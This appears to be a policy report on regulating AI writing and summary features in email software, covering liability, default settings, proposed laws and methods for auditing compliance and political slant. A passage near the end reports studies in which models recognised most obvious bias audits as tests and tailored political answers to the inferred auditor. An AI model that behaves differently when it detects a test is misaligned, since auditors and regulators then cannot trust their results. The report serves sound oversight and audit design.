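Section 230 shields online services only from liability for other people's information, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A company whose model writes a new false sentence fits that definition fairly clearly, and OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in *Walters*. A company would argue that its model only rearranges what others wrote, but that is a poor description of a model that makes up an embezzlement accusation.

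Summaries that only cut text have better legal protection. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google had shortened a page in its search results in a way that put a man's name near the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because automatic trimming did not make it responsible for the content. By that reasoning, a summary made only from the sender's own sentences would be fairly safe even if the cuts misled the reader, but a rewritten summary would not be.

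The company could use the same distinction against the patient on blood thinners, arguing that leaving out the clinic's sentence about ibuprofen was also just trimming. He would then have to base his claim on the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another appeals court allowed such a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. It reasoned that the duty to design a safe product is separate from a publisher's role. A company that copied the sender's exact words would reduce its defamation risk, but it would still have to defend a design that dropped a safety warning.

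### Apple's false news alerts

Apple's notification summaries are the best-known example of a built-in feature that misreported the news. In November 2024, one condensed New York Times alerts into a statement that Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In December, another falsely announced under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple. In January, summaries of BBC alerts named Luke Littler as world darts champion before he had played the final, and falsely stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

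Apple first said it would make it clearer when an alert was a summary. On 16 January 2025, about five weeks after the BBC made its complaint public, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software. The change reached ordinary users later that month. Apple brought the summaries back in iOS 26 that September, asking users to opt in and warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning. Journalists and users had found the errors, which is one argument for requiring companies to report them.

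It would be hard to win a lawsuit over any of these alerts. A false report of Mangione's injury may not make anyone think worse of him, and some American courts no longer treat a false statement that someone is gay as defamatory. The harm to the BBC was more obvious, because readers saw its name above a claim it had never made. The BBC might have argued that Apple's summary falsely presented the claim as BBC journalism, but it would have struggled to prove a financial loss. Public complaints led to a change sooner than a lawsuit would have.

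### Why publication is hard to show

In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. A summary that falsely tells a user that their plumber has a conviction for theft can therefore count as published, even if nobody else reads it. In practice, suing is difficult because the plumber doesn't know about the summary. He can't see his customer's inbox, the summary may be gone the next day, and he has to identify the words before he can sue. If the same error appeared in a thousand inboxes, only the software company could find out.

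Even a plumber who has a screenshot of the summary may fail in a defamation claim. In *Jameel v Dow Jones* (2005), the English Court of Appeal stopped a claim over an online article that only five people in England had read, because so little was at stake. England and most of Australia now also require serious harm to reputation. One reader can be enough if that reader is, for example, the plumber's largest customer, but most people who read a summary won't be that important to its subject.

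Suggested replies raise a different problem. Suppose somebody asks how the plumber was and the program proposes a false answer, "Terrible, he overcharged us". If the user deletes it, the plumber's reputation doesn't suffer. If the user sends it, somebody else reads the statement and there is a written record of it. The user is then an obvious defendant, because they chose to send the words and are responsible for them in the ordinary way. The company may share that responsibility, though it will argue that the user adopted the statement.

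Data protection law does not require publication, so it can apply to a false statement that only its subject has seen. In 2024 a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself and got the false answer that he had murdered two of his sons. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator in 2025, because the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. A regulator can order a correction or impose a fine. The GDPR also allows compensation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that claimants must prove they suffered damage, but that non-material damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness.

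## Choosing which obligations to impose

The EU, the United States, the UK and Australia already have laws that cover some of the harms from built-in AI features, so a legislator's first job is to find what those laws leave out.

| Harm | EU | US | UK | Australia | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers misled about price or plans | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | FTC Act, section 5; state laws | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Australian Consumer Law | No general duty to offer a plan without AI |
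| Free feature that is default-on or hard to refuse | Same Directive, general test | Section 5, if the injury is substantial | Same Act, general test | No general ban on unfair practices as of late 2025 | The default alone is usually lawful |
| People unaware that they are dealing with AI | AI Act, Article 50 | Some state laws | No general duty | No general duty | Correspondents rarely learn that AI drafted a message |
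| Software that reads correspondents' messages | GDPR, ePrivacy Directive | Federal and state wiretap laws | UK GDPR, Investigatory Powers Act | Privacy Act, interception law | Unclear whose permission an unrequested feature needs |
| Customers tied to one assistant | Article 102, partly the Digital Markets Act | Antitrust law | Competition Act, strategic market status | Competition and Consumer Act | No standard for what the assistant writes |
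| Political slant that nobody intended | Practically nothing | Practically nothing | Practically nothing | Practically nothing | Almost the whole harm |
| Injury from a wrong summary | Product Liability Directive | State tort law | Consumer Protection Act 1987, doubtful for software | Australian Consumer Law, which counts software as goods | Lost money, in most places |

Someone who loses money because of a wrong summary may have the best chance of recovering it in Australia. The Australian Consumer Law lets people recover losses from misleading conduct in trade without proving that the company was careless. In 2013 the High Court held that Google had not itself misled anyone by displaying advertisers' misleading links, but Google would find it harder to deny responsibility for a sentence that its own model wrote. No court is known to have decided such a case.

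Otherwise, the gaps are much the same everywhere. A company can usually switch on a free feature for millions of people without asking them. Correspondents have few rights they could use in practice, because they seldom know the feature exists.

### How much a default decides

Suppose 100 million people use an email program and only 5% of them ever change a setting. The company's choice of default then decides whether the other 95 million are exposed to a drafting tool. If the tool is off by default, at most 5 million people will be exposed to it.

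Those numbers are invented, but some measured ones are close. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* announced that, from February 2026, users could block all the browser's current and future generative AI features from a single place in its settings. The Next Web's *Firefox's AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* reports that only 1% of users have turned everything off and another 3% have turned off some features. Firefox also has an optional chatbot sidebar, which 5% of users have tried, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Firefox wants to be the anti-Chrome browser for the AI era*. The opt-out and sidebar figures concern different features, and people have little reason to turn off a sidebar that opens only when they click it. Still, Firefox's users had demanded the switch so loudly that Mozilla's chief executive brought it forward.

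Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries for signals refusing the use of their content to train AI. The signal appeared on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when the company behind the software or hosting turned it on by default, but on at most 2.1% when site owners had to turn it on themselves. This wasn't an experiment, since owners choose their platforms, but it's unlikely that many chose one because of this setting.

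People respond more when asked. About 30% of Windows 10 users had turned down the default level of data collection in 2017, according to The Register's *70% of Windows 10 users are totally happy* (2017). Microsoft had recently begun to show that choice during installation, which probably helped. The default still matters when people are asked. In an experiment described in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), preselecting refusal doubled the odds that people refused, which would raise a refusal rate of 30% to about 46%.

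Users who leave a setting unchanged may not be content with it, though companies sometimes assume they are. In the early days of the PC, Spool's team collected several hundred people's settings files from Microsoft Word and found that fewer than 5% had changed anything (Spool, 2011, *Do users change their settings?*). Autosave was off by default, so nearly everyone worked without it. Users told the team that Microsoft must have had a reason, but a programmer had filled the file with zeroes as a placeholder and nobody had supplied the real defaults.

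### The cost of starting with everything off

A feature that starts off also fails some people, namely those who would have liked it. Let N be the number of users, w the share who would want the feature if they knew it, and s the share who change settings, and assume that whoever changes a setting does so for good reason. Then

$$\text{unwanted feature, default-on} = N(1 - w - s)$$

$$\text{missed feature, default-off} = N(w - s)$$

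If 40% of 100 million users want the tool and 5% of all users change the default to get what they want, default-on leaves 55 million people with a tool they don't want, while default-off leaves 35 million without one they would like. If 60% wanted it, the two figures would swap. The case for default-off therefore depends partly on how many people want the tool and partly on whether an unwanted suggestion is worse than a missed convenience. It probably is worse when the tool also reads other people's messages, because those people get no benefit from it.

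Asking everyone a plain question should work better than either default, but people are poor judges of things they haven't tried. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 2,354 people, nearly all of whom used Google. When Google users were just asked to choose a search engine, 1.2% picked Bing. Among those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose, 33% stayed with it. A software company can fairly argue that someone who has never seen a suggested reply can't judge whether it would be useful.

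A free trial is the obvious answer, but it has to end by asking users which option they want to keep. In another part of the experiment, Google users accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two days and got no reminder to switch back. Two months later, 46% were still using Bing. Of those, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to change back or been too lazy. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default everywhere would leave American users worse off by $73 each per year, but that following the default with a choice screen would reduce the loss to almost nothing.

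That last design suits a search engine better than a drafting tool. A trial of suggested replies would process the aunt's emails before anyone had agreed, so the user should at least have to start the trial.

### Opt-in and a lasting off switch

An opt-in rule addresses two harms, influence that nobody requested and the reading of messages without anybody's agreement. The evidence on defaults suggests that it would sharply cut the number of people exposed. Interested users could turn the feature on with one tap, though some would dismiss the prompt and miss out on the feature.

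A company could comply with a consent rule and still get nearly everyone to agree. It could tie the new tool to something people rely on, as Gmail once did by putting AI and mail sorting under one "smart features" setting, or it could offer only "Turn on" and "Maybe later" and ask again every week. The rule therefore needs to require a separate question for AI, an equally prominent "No", and a long wait before the company may ask again. California already makes businesses wait 12 months before asking people who refused the sale of their data to reconsider. Regulators also shouldn't accept a survey in which users report feeling in control, because people in the cookie experiments felt more in control when the designers had made one of the options harder to choose.

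A one-step off switch mainly protects people who already object, about 4% of users if the Firefox figures are typical. It therefore can't replace an opt-in, but it barely affects people who like the feature. A company could most easily defeat the switch by launching its next tool under a new name with a separate switch, so Mozilla's promise to cover future features is worth copying. A company could also hide the suggestions while its servers keep processing the thread, or disable the spam filter along with the AI. The law should require the switch to stop the processing as well as the display, stay in effect after updates, and leave other functions alone.

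### California's law on settings

California's AB 2561, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is the closest American law has come to this. As introduced in February 2026, the bill would have required every operating system and application to start with its most privacy-protective setting, and banned changes to privacy settings without the user's explicit consent.

TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives, opposed the bill with two other business groups. It argued that no single setting is the most protective, because blocking phishing can require more data, and that AI assistants depend on context. It also argued that asking every user before each change would delay improvements to safety and privacy. This last argument was a good one, because the bill as written would have stopped a company from tightening a setting on its own initiative.

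The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), in *AB 2561 (Valencia)*, proposed amendments that removed the rule on defaults and narrowed the ban to cover only undoing a choice the user had actively made. The amended bill passed its final votes by 79 to 0 and 40 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB2561*, 2026), and the governor signed it (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Legislation*, 2026). In California, at least, a lasting off switch was politically easier to enact than a protective default.

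In supporting the bill, the Consumer Federation of California pointed to companies that add AI tools to email and search and opt people in automatically. The final law does little to stop this, because a company that places a new drafting tool under an old setting the user never touched hasn't reversed any choice the user made. Sourcepoint's *California’s 2027 Privacy Bills Explained* (2026) notes that the law covers only options in a privacy menu or a menu with a similar label. A company could put its AI switch under "Writing tools" and argue that the law doesn't apply.

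AB 2561 has no penalty of its own either. Public prosecutors could probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. Private plaintiffs would have to show they lost money or property, which is difficult for someone whose free drafting tool came back on.

### A separate plan, notices and marks

A duty to offer a separately priced plan without the AI would help people who are paying for something they don't use. It would have prevented most of the trouble over Microsoft 365, but there is little evidence that people choose such plans unless they save a substantial amount. Hardly anyone bought the version of Windows without a media player when it cost the same as the full version. The duty could also make AI more expensive for those who want it, because fewer customers would share its cost.

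If a rule required companies to offer a discounted plan without AI, a company could comply by taking a few cents off the price, or make the plan worse over time by withholding updates. Regulators would struggle to calculate the right discount. A simpler rule would apply only when a company adds AI and raises the price. Existing subscribers could keep the old features at the old price for two years, with security updates, and the company would have to list both plans in the renewal email.

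A notice shown when someone uses a feature can tell them that it is there and where to turn it off. This is useful even though warnings did not stop the Cornell participants from shifting their views. Too many notices would annoy users, and a company could comply with just a sparkle icon and the word "smart". Small businesses might also bear some of the cost of telling their customers about AI. In an interview with Michigan Public (2025), Daniel Castro of the industry-supported think tank ITIF gave the example of an electrician who uses AI to answer questions about availability.

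In the United States, required warnings can also conflict with the First Amendment. A federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring repeated pop-up warnings for young users of social media because it likely violated the amendment, according to MultiState's *Inside Florida's “AI Bill of Rights”*. A single factual notice should be easier to defend than a warning every half hour.

Marking helps people other than the user, and only when the text is long enough or the program adds a record to the message header. It also reduces users' privacy about how they write. The obvious way to avoid marking is to deliver a long email as a series of short suggestions. Since August 2026, California has broadened its own marking law with an amendment, SB 1000, that removes the threshold of a million monthly users, but Frankfurt Kurnit's summary mentions no extension to text.

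### Limits on steering

For paid influence, a ban seems better than a label, since the recipient of a suggested reply would never see the label. ScheerPost's *The Next Dark Pattern* (2026), an opinion piece, cites research in which people failed to notice hidden advertisements in chatbot answers and even preferred the answers that contained them. If companies could not sell space in users' messages, users would lose very little, though the companies might lose some income that helps keep the product free.

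The AI Advertising Disclosure Act, which Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in the US House in August 2026, would require chatbots and generative search engines to disclose when a commercial arrangement led them to recommend or favourably mention a product (Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, *Magaziner Introduces Bill*, 2026). Consumers harmed by a violation could sue. Whether the bill would cover a suggested reply depends on how broadly courts read "chatbot". A company could avoid a rule limited to payments by accepting other favours, so the ban should cover any commercial benefit tied to a suggestion's wording.

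Political steering needs a lighter rule than a broad duty of neutrality. A company could be required to ensure that unrequested suggestions don't change merely because the candidates' names do. This would make suggestions somewhat blander. The company could comply by suggesting nothing after any candidate's name, which would be a good result, but withholding suggestions after only one candidate's name would defeat the rule's purpose.

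Informal pressure from officials could also lead to lawsuits. The Preventing AI Censorship Act, listed in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), would let citizens sue when federal employees push AI providers to limit outputs in ways that violate First Amendment rights.

### Accuracy, error reports and outside research

An accuracy standard for summaries would address mistakes like the omitted instruction about ibuprofen. There is no good evidence yet on how much it would improve email summaries, but AI Forensics' comparison of Apple's model with Google's suggests that some errors are avoidable.

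A standard based on overall accuracy would be easy to meet and nearly useless. If one message in a hundred contains a medical instruction and the software omits a tenth of those instructions, it can still summarize 99.9% of messages correctly. The standard should therefore cover the details that do damage when they are wrong, such as dates, amounts of money, negations and medical instructions. A company could meet even that standard by writing summaries too vague to contain an error ("Your clinic has sent an update"), but these would at least make people open the email. Users would lose some informative summaries, mostly of messages they ought to read anyway.

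Reporting an error takes users almost no effort, and collecting the reports can reveal the same mistake in thousands of inboxes, which no individual user can see. Apple suspended its news summaries after the BBC complained publicly, but errors in summaries of private emails have no comparable organization to publicize them. A duty to handle error reports should require a visible report button, a deadline for correcting serious errors and a published count of reports. Otherwise, a company could log every complaint as "feedback" and do nothing. Users should be able to report an error without sharing the whole thread.

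Outside researchers need to test a product to find a slant in it, but most email features have no equivalent of the developer interface that AI Forensics used to test Apple's model. Researchers given access should use invented messages and test accounts, so that they don't expose anyone's correspondence. The law would have to stop companies from undermining this access by supplying an old model, limiting the number of tests or forbidding publication.

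### The argument over whether to legislate

Goutbeek (2025) recounts in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the European Commission that existing law already covers the harms its proposed Digital Fairness Act addresses. They are largely right about hidden prices and tied products. Goutbeek accepts that another layer of law can make things worse, but replies that enforcement is too slow. By November 2025, the Commission had opened four investigations into TikTok in less than two years and finished only one, about a rewards programme that TikTok had quickly withdrawn. Goutbeek concludes that the EU needs specific prohibitions, not more general principles.

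Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), academics who called for an ambitious Act before the Commission proposed it, see a more basic problem. They think existing law focuses on whether a company impaired a particular decision, while the harm comes from designs that serve the company's interests over time. They would make it a breach to exploit the imbalance between company and consumer, and require companies to show that their designs don't exploit it.

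This would avoid having to settle whether pressing Tab is a transactional decision. But a reversed burden of proof is hard to meet when the alleged harm is a small shift in opinion, because even a large experiment may not rule one out. The law would have to specify how much evidence is enough.

Civil liberties groups also dislike manipulative design, but they worry about the remedies. EFF's *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026) urges the EU to prohibit dark patterns and tackle manipulative defaults "without resorting to design mandates", and warns against protections that require more surveillance, such as compulsory age checks. Its objection to design mandates arguably applies to a compulsory opt-in, but it does not apply to a ban on overriding a user's choice.

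EFF also wants the law to recognise automatic privacy signals from browsers and phones. A user could then refuse AI features in every program with one signal. California has set a precedent with a law that requires browsers to offer a signal against data sharing from January 2027. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill that also covered phones, citing the burden on makers of operating systems, according to The Record's *Legislation to mandate universal data privacy opt-outs vetoed in California*.

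American reformers have mostly concentrated on chatbots. A New Jersey bill introduced in October 2026, A5607, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to Giella (2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). According to Steptoe's summary, the federal People-First Chatbot Act would require providers to get adults' affirmative consent before training AI on their chat logs. Neither bill is aimed at writing tools built into other software, such as sentence completion in Outlook.

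### A scheme that rises with the feature

Regulators could reasonably impose more duties on a feature as it writes more, acts with less supervision or affects more people besides the user. Every feature would need an off switch that stays off, and none could insert paid text in anything the user might send.

| Feature | How it starts | Further duties |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar correction | On | Show any edit that could change the meaning and let the user reject it |
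| Completion of a few words | On, with one notice | No unrequested opinions about candidates |
| Completion of a sentence or more | Off until the user says yes | Same, plus access for researchers |
| Suggested reply | Off until the user says yes | Same, plus a record in the message header and use of the open thread only |
| Draft written on instruction | Available, but idle until asked | Marking of long text |
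| Summary | Off until the user says yes | Accuracy standard for harmful errors, error reports, original one tap away |
| Agent that sends messages | Off until the user sets its limits | Approval of each message or a label for the recipient, plus a log the user can read |

Small companies could be exempt from having to give researchers access. The two-year right to an old plan would apply only where a company had raised the price.

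If an email program added suggested replies under an opt-in rule, a user opening an email after the update would see no drafts, only a question: "Show replies written by AI? To write them, we will process the conversations you open, including other people's messages." The "Yes" and "No" buttons would be the same size. If the user ignored the question, the feature would stay off, and the company couldn't ask again for 12 months. The user could first try the feature on an invented email, which partly answers the objection that people can't judge what they haven't used.

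Suppose the user says yes. When the aunt asks about the cake, the program offers "Cake would be lovely!", labeled "AI draft", and nobody can pay to have a bakery added. When the aunt asks which candidate for mayor is better, the program can offer "Let's talk about it on Sunday" but can't pick a candidate. If the user then asks for help explaining why one candidate is better, the program writes the argument because the user requested it. When the aunt asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets, a cautious company would offer no reply.

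The message header records that AI drafted the reply. The reply carries no visible label because a person has read it and chosen to send it. If the user later turns the feature off, the program stops processing threads for suggestions, and no update may reverse that. At work, the employer decides whether to make the feature available, and each employee then gets the same question.

If 40% of users would want the feature and a fifth of those ignore the question, 32 million people get it and 8 million who would want it don't. Under default-on, 55 million would have it without wanting it. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented, and they assume that people who don't want the feature say no.

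Users may come to hate being asked. Cookie banners were introduced to ask permission, but people now click them to make them go away. Asking once about all writing tools and once about summaries would annoy users less than asking about each feature, but then a user couldn't accept completions and refuse suggested replies without opening the settings.

The line between a few words and a sentence is also arbitrary. A company could suggest an argument eight words at a time and never fall under the stricter rules. Counting the AI's share of the whole message would close that loophole, but the rule would be more complicated and require more monitoring of what people write.

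US courts might well strike down the rule on candidates under the First Amendment, even though it covers only text that nobody requested. An American version could drop that rule and keep the off switch, the ban on paid text and the error reports, which raise fewer constitutional problems.

The most serious objection is that nobody has measured how far a commercial email program shifts its users' opinions. If the effect is tiny, the opt-in for completions would inconvenience millions of people for little gain. The opt-in for suggested replies and summaries is easier to justify, because those features process other people's messages whether or not they influence anyone. A legislator who finds the evidence of influence too weak could leave completions on by default for now, require researcher access, and tighten the rule if the product proves to be slanted.

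## Checking whether a company complies

A duty to leave a feature off, mark its text or treat two candidates alike is worth little if nobody can check whether the company complies. An authority, auditor or consumer group can do much of the checking from outside, with test accounts, invented messages and a screen recorder. They should first write down what they will test and what would count as a failure, because it's easy to find a problem, or excuse one, after seeing the results. They need to keep the original files from every test and record the date, the account's country and age, the device and the program's version. It also helps to store a hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if the file were changed.

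### Settings

If the law requires suggested replies to be off by default, testers can open new accounts and record the whole sign-up. They need to do this in each relevant country, since Google's smart features, for example, are off by default in Ireland but on in the United States. If a tester taps "Continue" on a prompt during sign-up, the company can say the tester chose the setting. New accounts don't show what happened to people who joined years ago, so testers also need volunteers with older accounts to record their settings before and after a planned launch.

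Next the testers turn the feature off, count the steps from the inbox, and compare that number with the number of steps needed to turn it on. Google lists six steps on a computer for the setting that covers Gemini in Workspace, starting with opening Gmail. That is one of three separate smart-feature settings. Turning off the one for Gmail, Chat and Meet leaves some features available because they have their own switches, so the testers have to try each feature after using a switch. They should also check whether the company's privacy policy leads to the switch. EPIC's *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI failed to link their data-sharing opt-out forms clearly.

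Counting steps misses some obstacles. For *Imposing AI* (2025), Beignon, Thibault and Maudet collected 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 programs that had added AI. In Notion, a note-taking program, users could delete other fields but only "ignore" the AI summary field, and other programs offered "maybe later" instead of a plain no. The researchers gave no percentages because they mostly gathered examples from programs they and their contacts used. The paper's categories make a good checklist, but an authority that wants to measure how common a practice is needs to choose its sample in advance.

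The testers repeat all this after each update, on a phone and on a new computer. According to Google's help page, changes apply on every device where the user is signed in, but some changes made on a computer don't reach the mobile app. In *Old habits die hard*, Mozilla promises that Firefox keeps a user's refusal of AI through updates, and complains that a new Windows PC goes back to Microsoft's own defaults. Mozilla competes with Microsoft, but anyone can test both claims. To show a breach of California's new law on settings, a tester would want recordings of the user turning the feature off and of the feature running again after the update.

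### Marking

To test machine-readable marking, the tester generates texts of several lengths, some well above the 200 tokens at which the EU code calls for a watermark, and saves each exactly as it appeared. The tester then pastes one copy into another program as plain text, forwards a second by email, edits a third lightly and rewrites much of a fourth. The light edit is the most realistic, because when the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues edited the AI's paragraph at all, the result was typically still about 96% the same. The tester runs the company's detection tool on every copy and keeps the results, the tool's version and the full source of each email, which would show any record in the header.

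The tester also has to run the tool on text that people wrote without AI, since a tool that flagged everything would pass the first test. If it flags none of 100 such texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, because the upper 95% limit after n trials with no errors is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts with no false alarms. A consumer group may be unable to run these tests, because the code reserves watermark detection in free-form text for specialists, but the group can give its samples to an authority.

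### Summaries

Every summary leaves something out, so the testers must decide beforehand which details should be kept. Two people separately list the dates, amounts, negations and medical instructions in each source message before they see the summary. They then count omissions as a share of those details, and invented statements as a share of all statements in the summaries. Suppose 500 messages contain 300 essential details, of which the summaries omit 24, and 15 of the summaries' 1,000 statements have no basis in the messages. The omission rate is 8% and the invention rate is 1.5%. A combined score would hide this difference, and a company could eliminate invented statements by copying the sender's sentences while still omitting the same details.

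Few emails contain medical instructions, so the testers should write plenty that do and report the results for those separately. They should also have the software summarise each message several times, because a single run can't reveal inconsistency. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions and found the answers inconsistent as well as incomplete. The file for each message should hold the source, every summary and both people's scores.

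ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) similarly separated the types of error. Of chatbots' answers to general voting questions in English, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. About 29% had some fault, but only 12% could meaningfully have misled a voter.

AI Forensics' audit of Apple's summaries is the closest published example of how to check a built-in AI feature. According to The Decoder, the audit used 200 stories, each in four versions that differed in the main character's ethnicity, and Apple's model summarised every version ten times. AI Forensics measured dropped details separately from invented ones. In one test, the text did not say which of two clients had tested positive, and the summary picked the gay client. In *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases*, AppleInsider calls the deliberately ambiguous pronouns the audit's biggest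 flaw, because real messages may contain few of them. The error rates are therefore a poor estimate for an ordinary inbox, but the summary still should not have picked a client.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) also tested Apple's AI with questions about which moral values matter most, and found it fairly balanced. Both results can be true, because a model can answer questions about ethics even-handedly and still add a stereotype to a summary. A company therefore can't use a good score on a questionnaire to rebut a finding about its summaries.

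### Slant

The most direct test for slant is a paired-draft audit. The tester writes an opening such as "I heard ___ speak last night and", inserts one candidate's name, saves the completion, then repeats this with the other candidate's name, changing nothing else. The same method works for products, such as Google Meet and Zoom, or for names associated with different ethnic groups. Someone then blanks out the names so that people's own preferences between the candidates can't affect how favourable they rate each completion.

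Take an invented example with 1,000 drafts for each of two candidates for mayor. Raters judge 62% of the completions favourable for one and 55% for the other. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one audit to the next, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1000} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 points. The 7-point gap is therefore about 3.2 standard errors. If the software treated both names alike, a gap this large would appear about once in 700 audits.

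This calculation assumes 1,000 independent drafts per side. If the tester wrote only 100 openings and ran each one ten times, the drafts are not independent, and *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, warns that treating them as independent understates the standard error. The tester should instead calculate the gap for each opening, then the standard deviation of the 100 gaps. If that is 40 points, the standard error is 40/√100, or 4 points, and the 7-point gap is 1.75 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Writing more openings would reduce the standard error much more than rerunning the same ones.

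Other mistakes in a test's design can make a bias appear where there is none or hide a real one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests to judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, a 5% threshold would produce about two false positives. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they measured. A side test seemed to show a large racial difference, but it almost vanished when they compared results for the same applications.

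An email audit should use exactly the same openings for each name, and swap the order of the names whenever both appear in a message. It should also include a control set of drafts with a known, planted bias, to check that the method can detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran's method reliably recovered large planted differences but not the smallest ones, so their results don't rule out a small bias.

Audits that compare demographic groups need more than one cue for each group, because *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group changed the results. Audits also need to account for the recipient. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), three models wrote more assertively to men and younger people and more warmly to women and older people, and the differences grew when the models had more context. An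 email program has a great deal of context, but the study tested models rather than a product.

There seems to be no published paired audit of text completions or suggested replies in a commercial email program. The closest product audits are of search boxes. For *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) collected 21,407 Google suggestions for 55 German politicians by adding each letter of the alphabet to a name, then entering each suggestion to get more. A politician's gender was associated with how often the suggestions concerned politics or places, but explained less than a tenth of the variation. They had to drop Gerd Müller, a former minister, because most of his suggestions were about the footballer of the same name. A paired-draft audit would have the same problem if one candidate for mayor had a famous namesake.

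### Why a significant gap may still be lawful

A difference of 3.2 standard errors is good evidence that the software treats the two names differently, if the drafts are independent. Whether that is unlawful depends on the size of the gap, the reason for it and the rule that applies.

With 100,000 drafts per side, even a half-point gap would be statistically significant, though hardly anyone would notice it. A regulator should therefore decide in advance the smallest gap that would justify action. If that gap were 5 points, the invented audit would be inconclusive, because its 95% range runs from about 2.7 to 11.3 points.

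The candidates' records might also explain the difference. The tester can check this by adding openings that state the same facts about both candidates. No general rule requires political neutrality, but an unjustified difference would be strong evidence of a breach of the narrower rule proposed earlier, that unrequested suggestions must not change merely because the names do. Competition law and the AI Act's ban on manipulation require evidence of effects beyond the text, such as harm to rivals or changed decisions, which counting drafts cannot provide.

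### How a careful check can fail

Personalisation is the hardest problem for an outside tester. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put standard political questions to six models. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 points. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less. An email program can have years of messages from which to infer a user's politics, so an empty test account may produce results that almost no real user sees. The tester needs several accounts, each containing invented correspondence with a different political leaning, and should report the results for each separately. Audits across countries also need to test in local languages. The bots in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and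 language models* (2026) searched in English, the local language or both, and people checked the translations.

Models can also recognise a test. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models were asked to describe in their own words what a request was for. They identified 89% of the obvious audits as fairness or bias tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones. Testers should therefore mix test openings with ordinary messages, such as ones about lunch or invoices.

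Companies often release a feature to some users first. If 10% of accounts have it, a tester with five accounts has a 59% chance of not seeing it in any of them. With 30 accounts, the chance falls to about 4%. A tester who doesn't see the feature should record "not seen in 30 accounts", with the dates, rather than "absent".

The model may also change after the audit. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how models from several companies judged start-ups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later. That model had kept its name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The providers' stated notice periods for retiring models ranged from none to six months. Facchini recommends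 a version record with every response and a new audit after every model change, which makes more sense than an annual certificate. Gmail shows its users no such record, so an outside tester can only rerun the same set of drafts, perhaps every week, and look for a sudden change in the results.

### Getting the company's records

Outside tests can't show whether a server keeps processing messages after the user turns a feature off, or which suggestions millions of real users saw. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a report on the 2024 German state elections, says that its research improved Copilot's safeguards in German but that barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on other chatbots. Unlike such groups, authorities can demand this kind of data from companies.

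| Who can ask | Legal power | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI market surveillance authorities and, for some systems, the AI Office | AI Act with Regulation 2019/1020 | Documents, technical data and necessary access to software; inspections |
| EU: consumer authorities, in cross-border cases | Regulation 2017/2394 | Any relevant documents or data; test purchases under a false name |
| EU: data protection authorities | GDPR, Article 58 | Information, personal data, access to premises and equipment |
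| EU: European Commission, in competition cases | Regulation 1/2003, Digital Markets Act | Company records; from gatekeepers, also data, algorithms and information about tests |
| UK: CMA | Consumer Rights Act 2015, Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Documents and information |
| UK: data protection regulator | Data Protection Act 2018 | Information, and access for an assessment |
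| US: FTC | FTC Act, sections 20 and 6(b) | Documents, written answers and testimony; special reports on a company's practices |
| US: state attorneys general | State consumer laws | Usually documents, answers and testimony |

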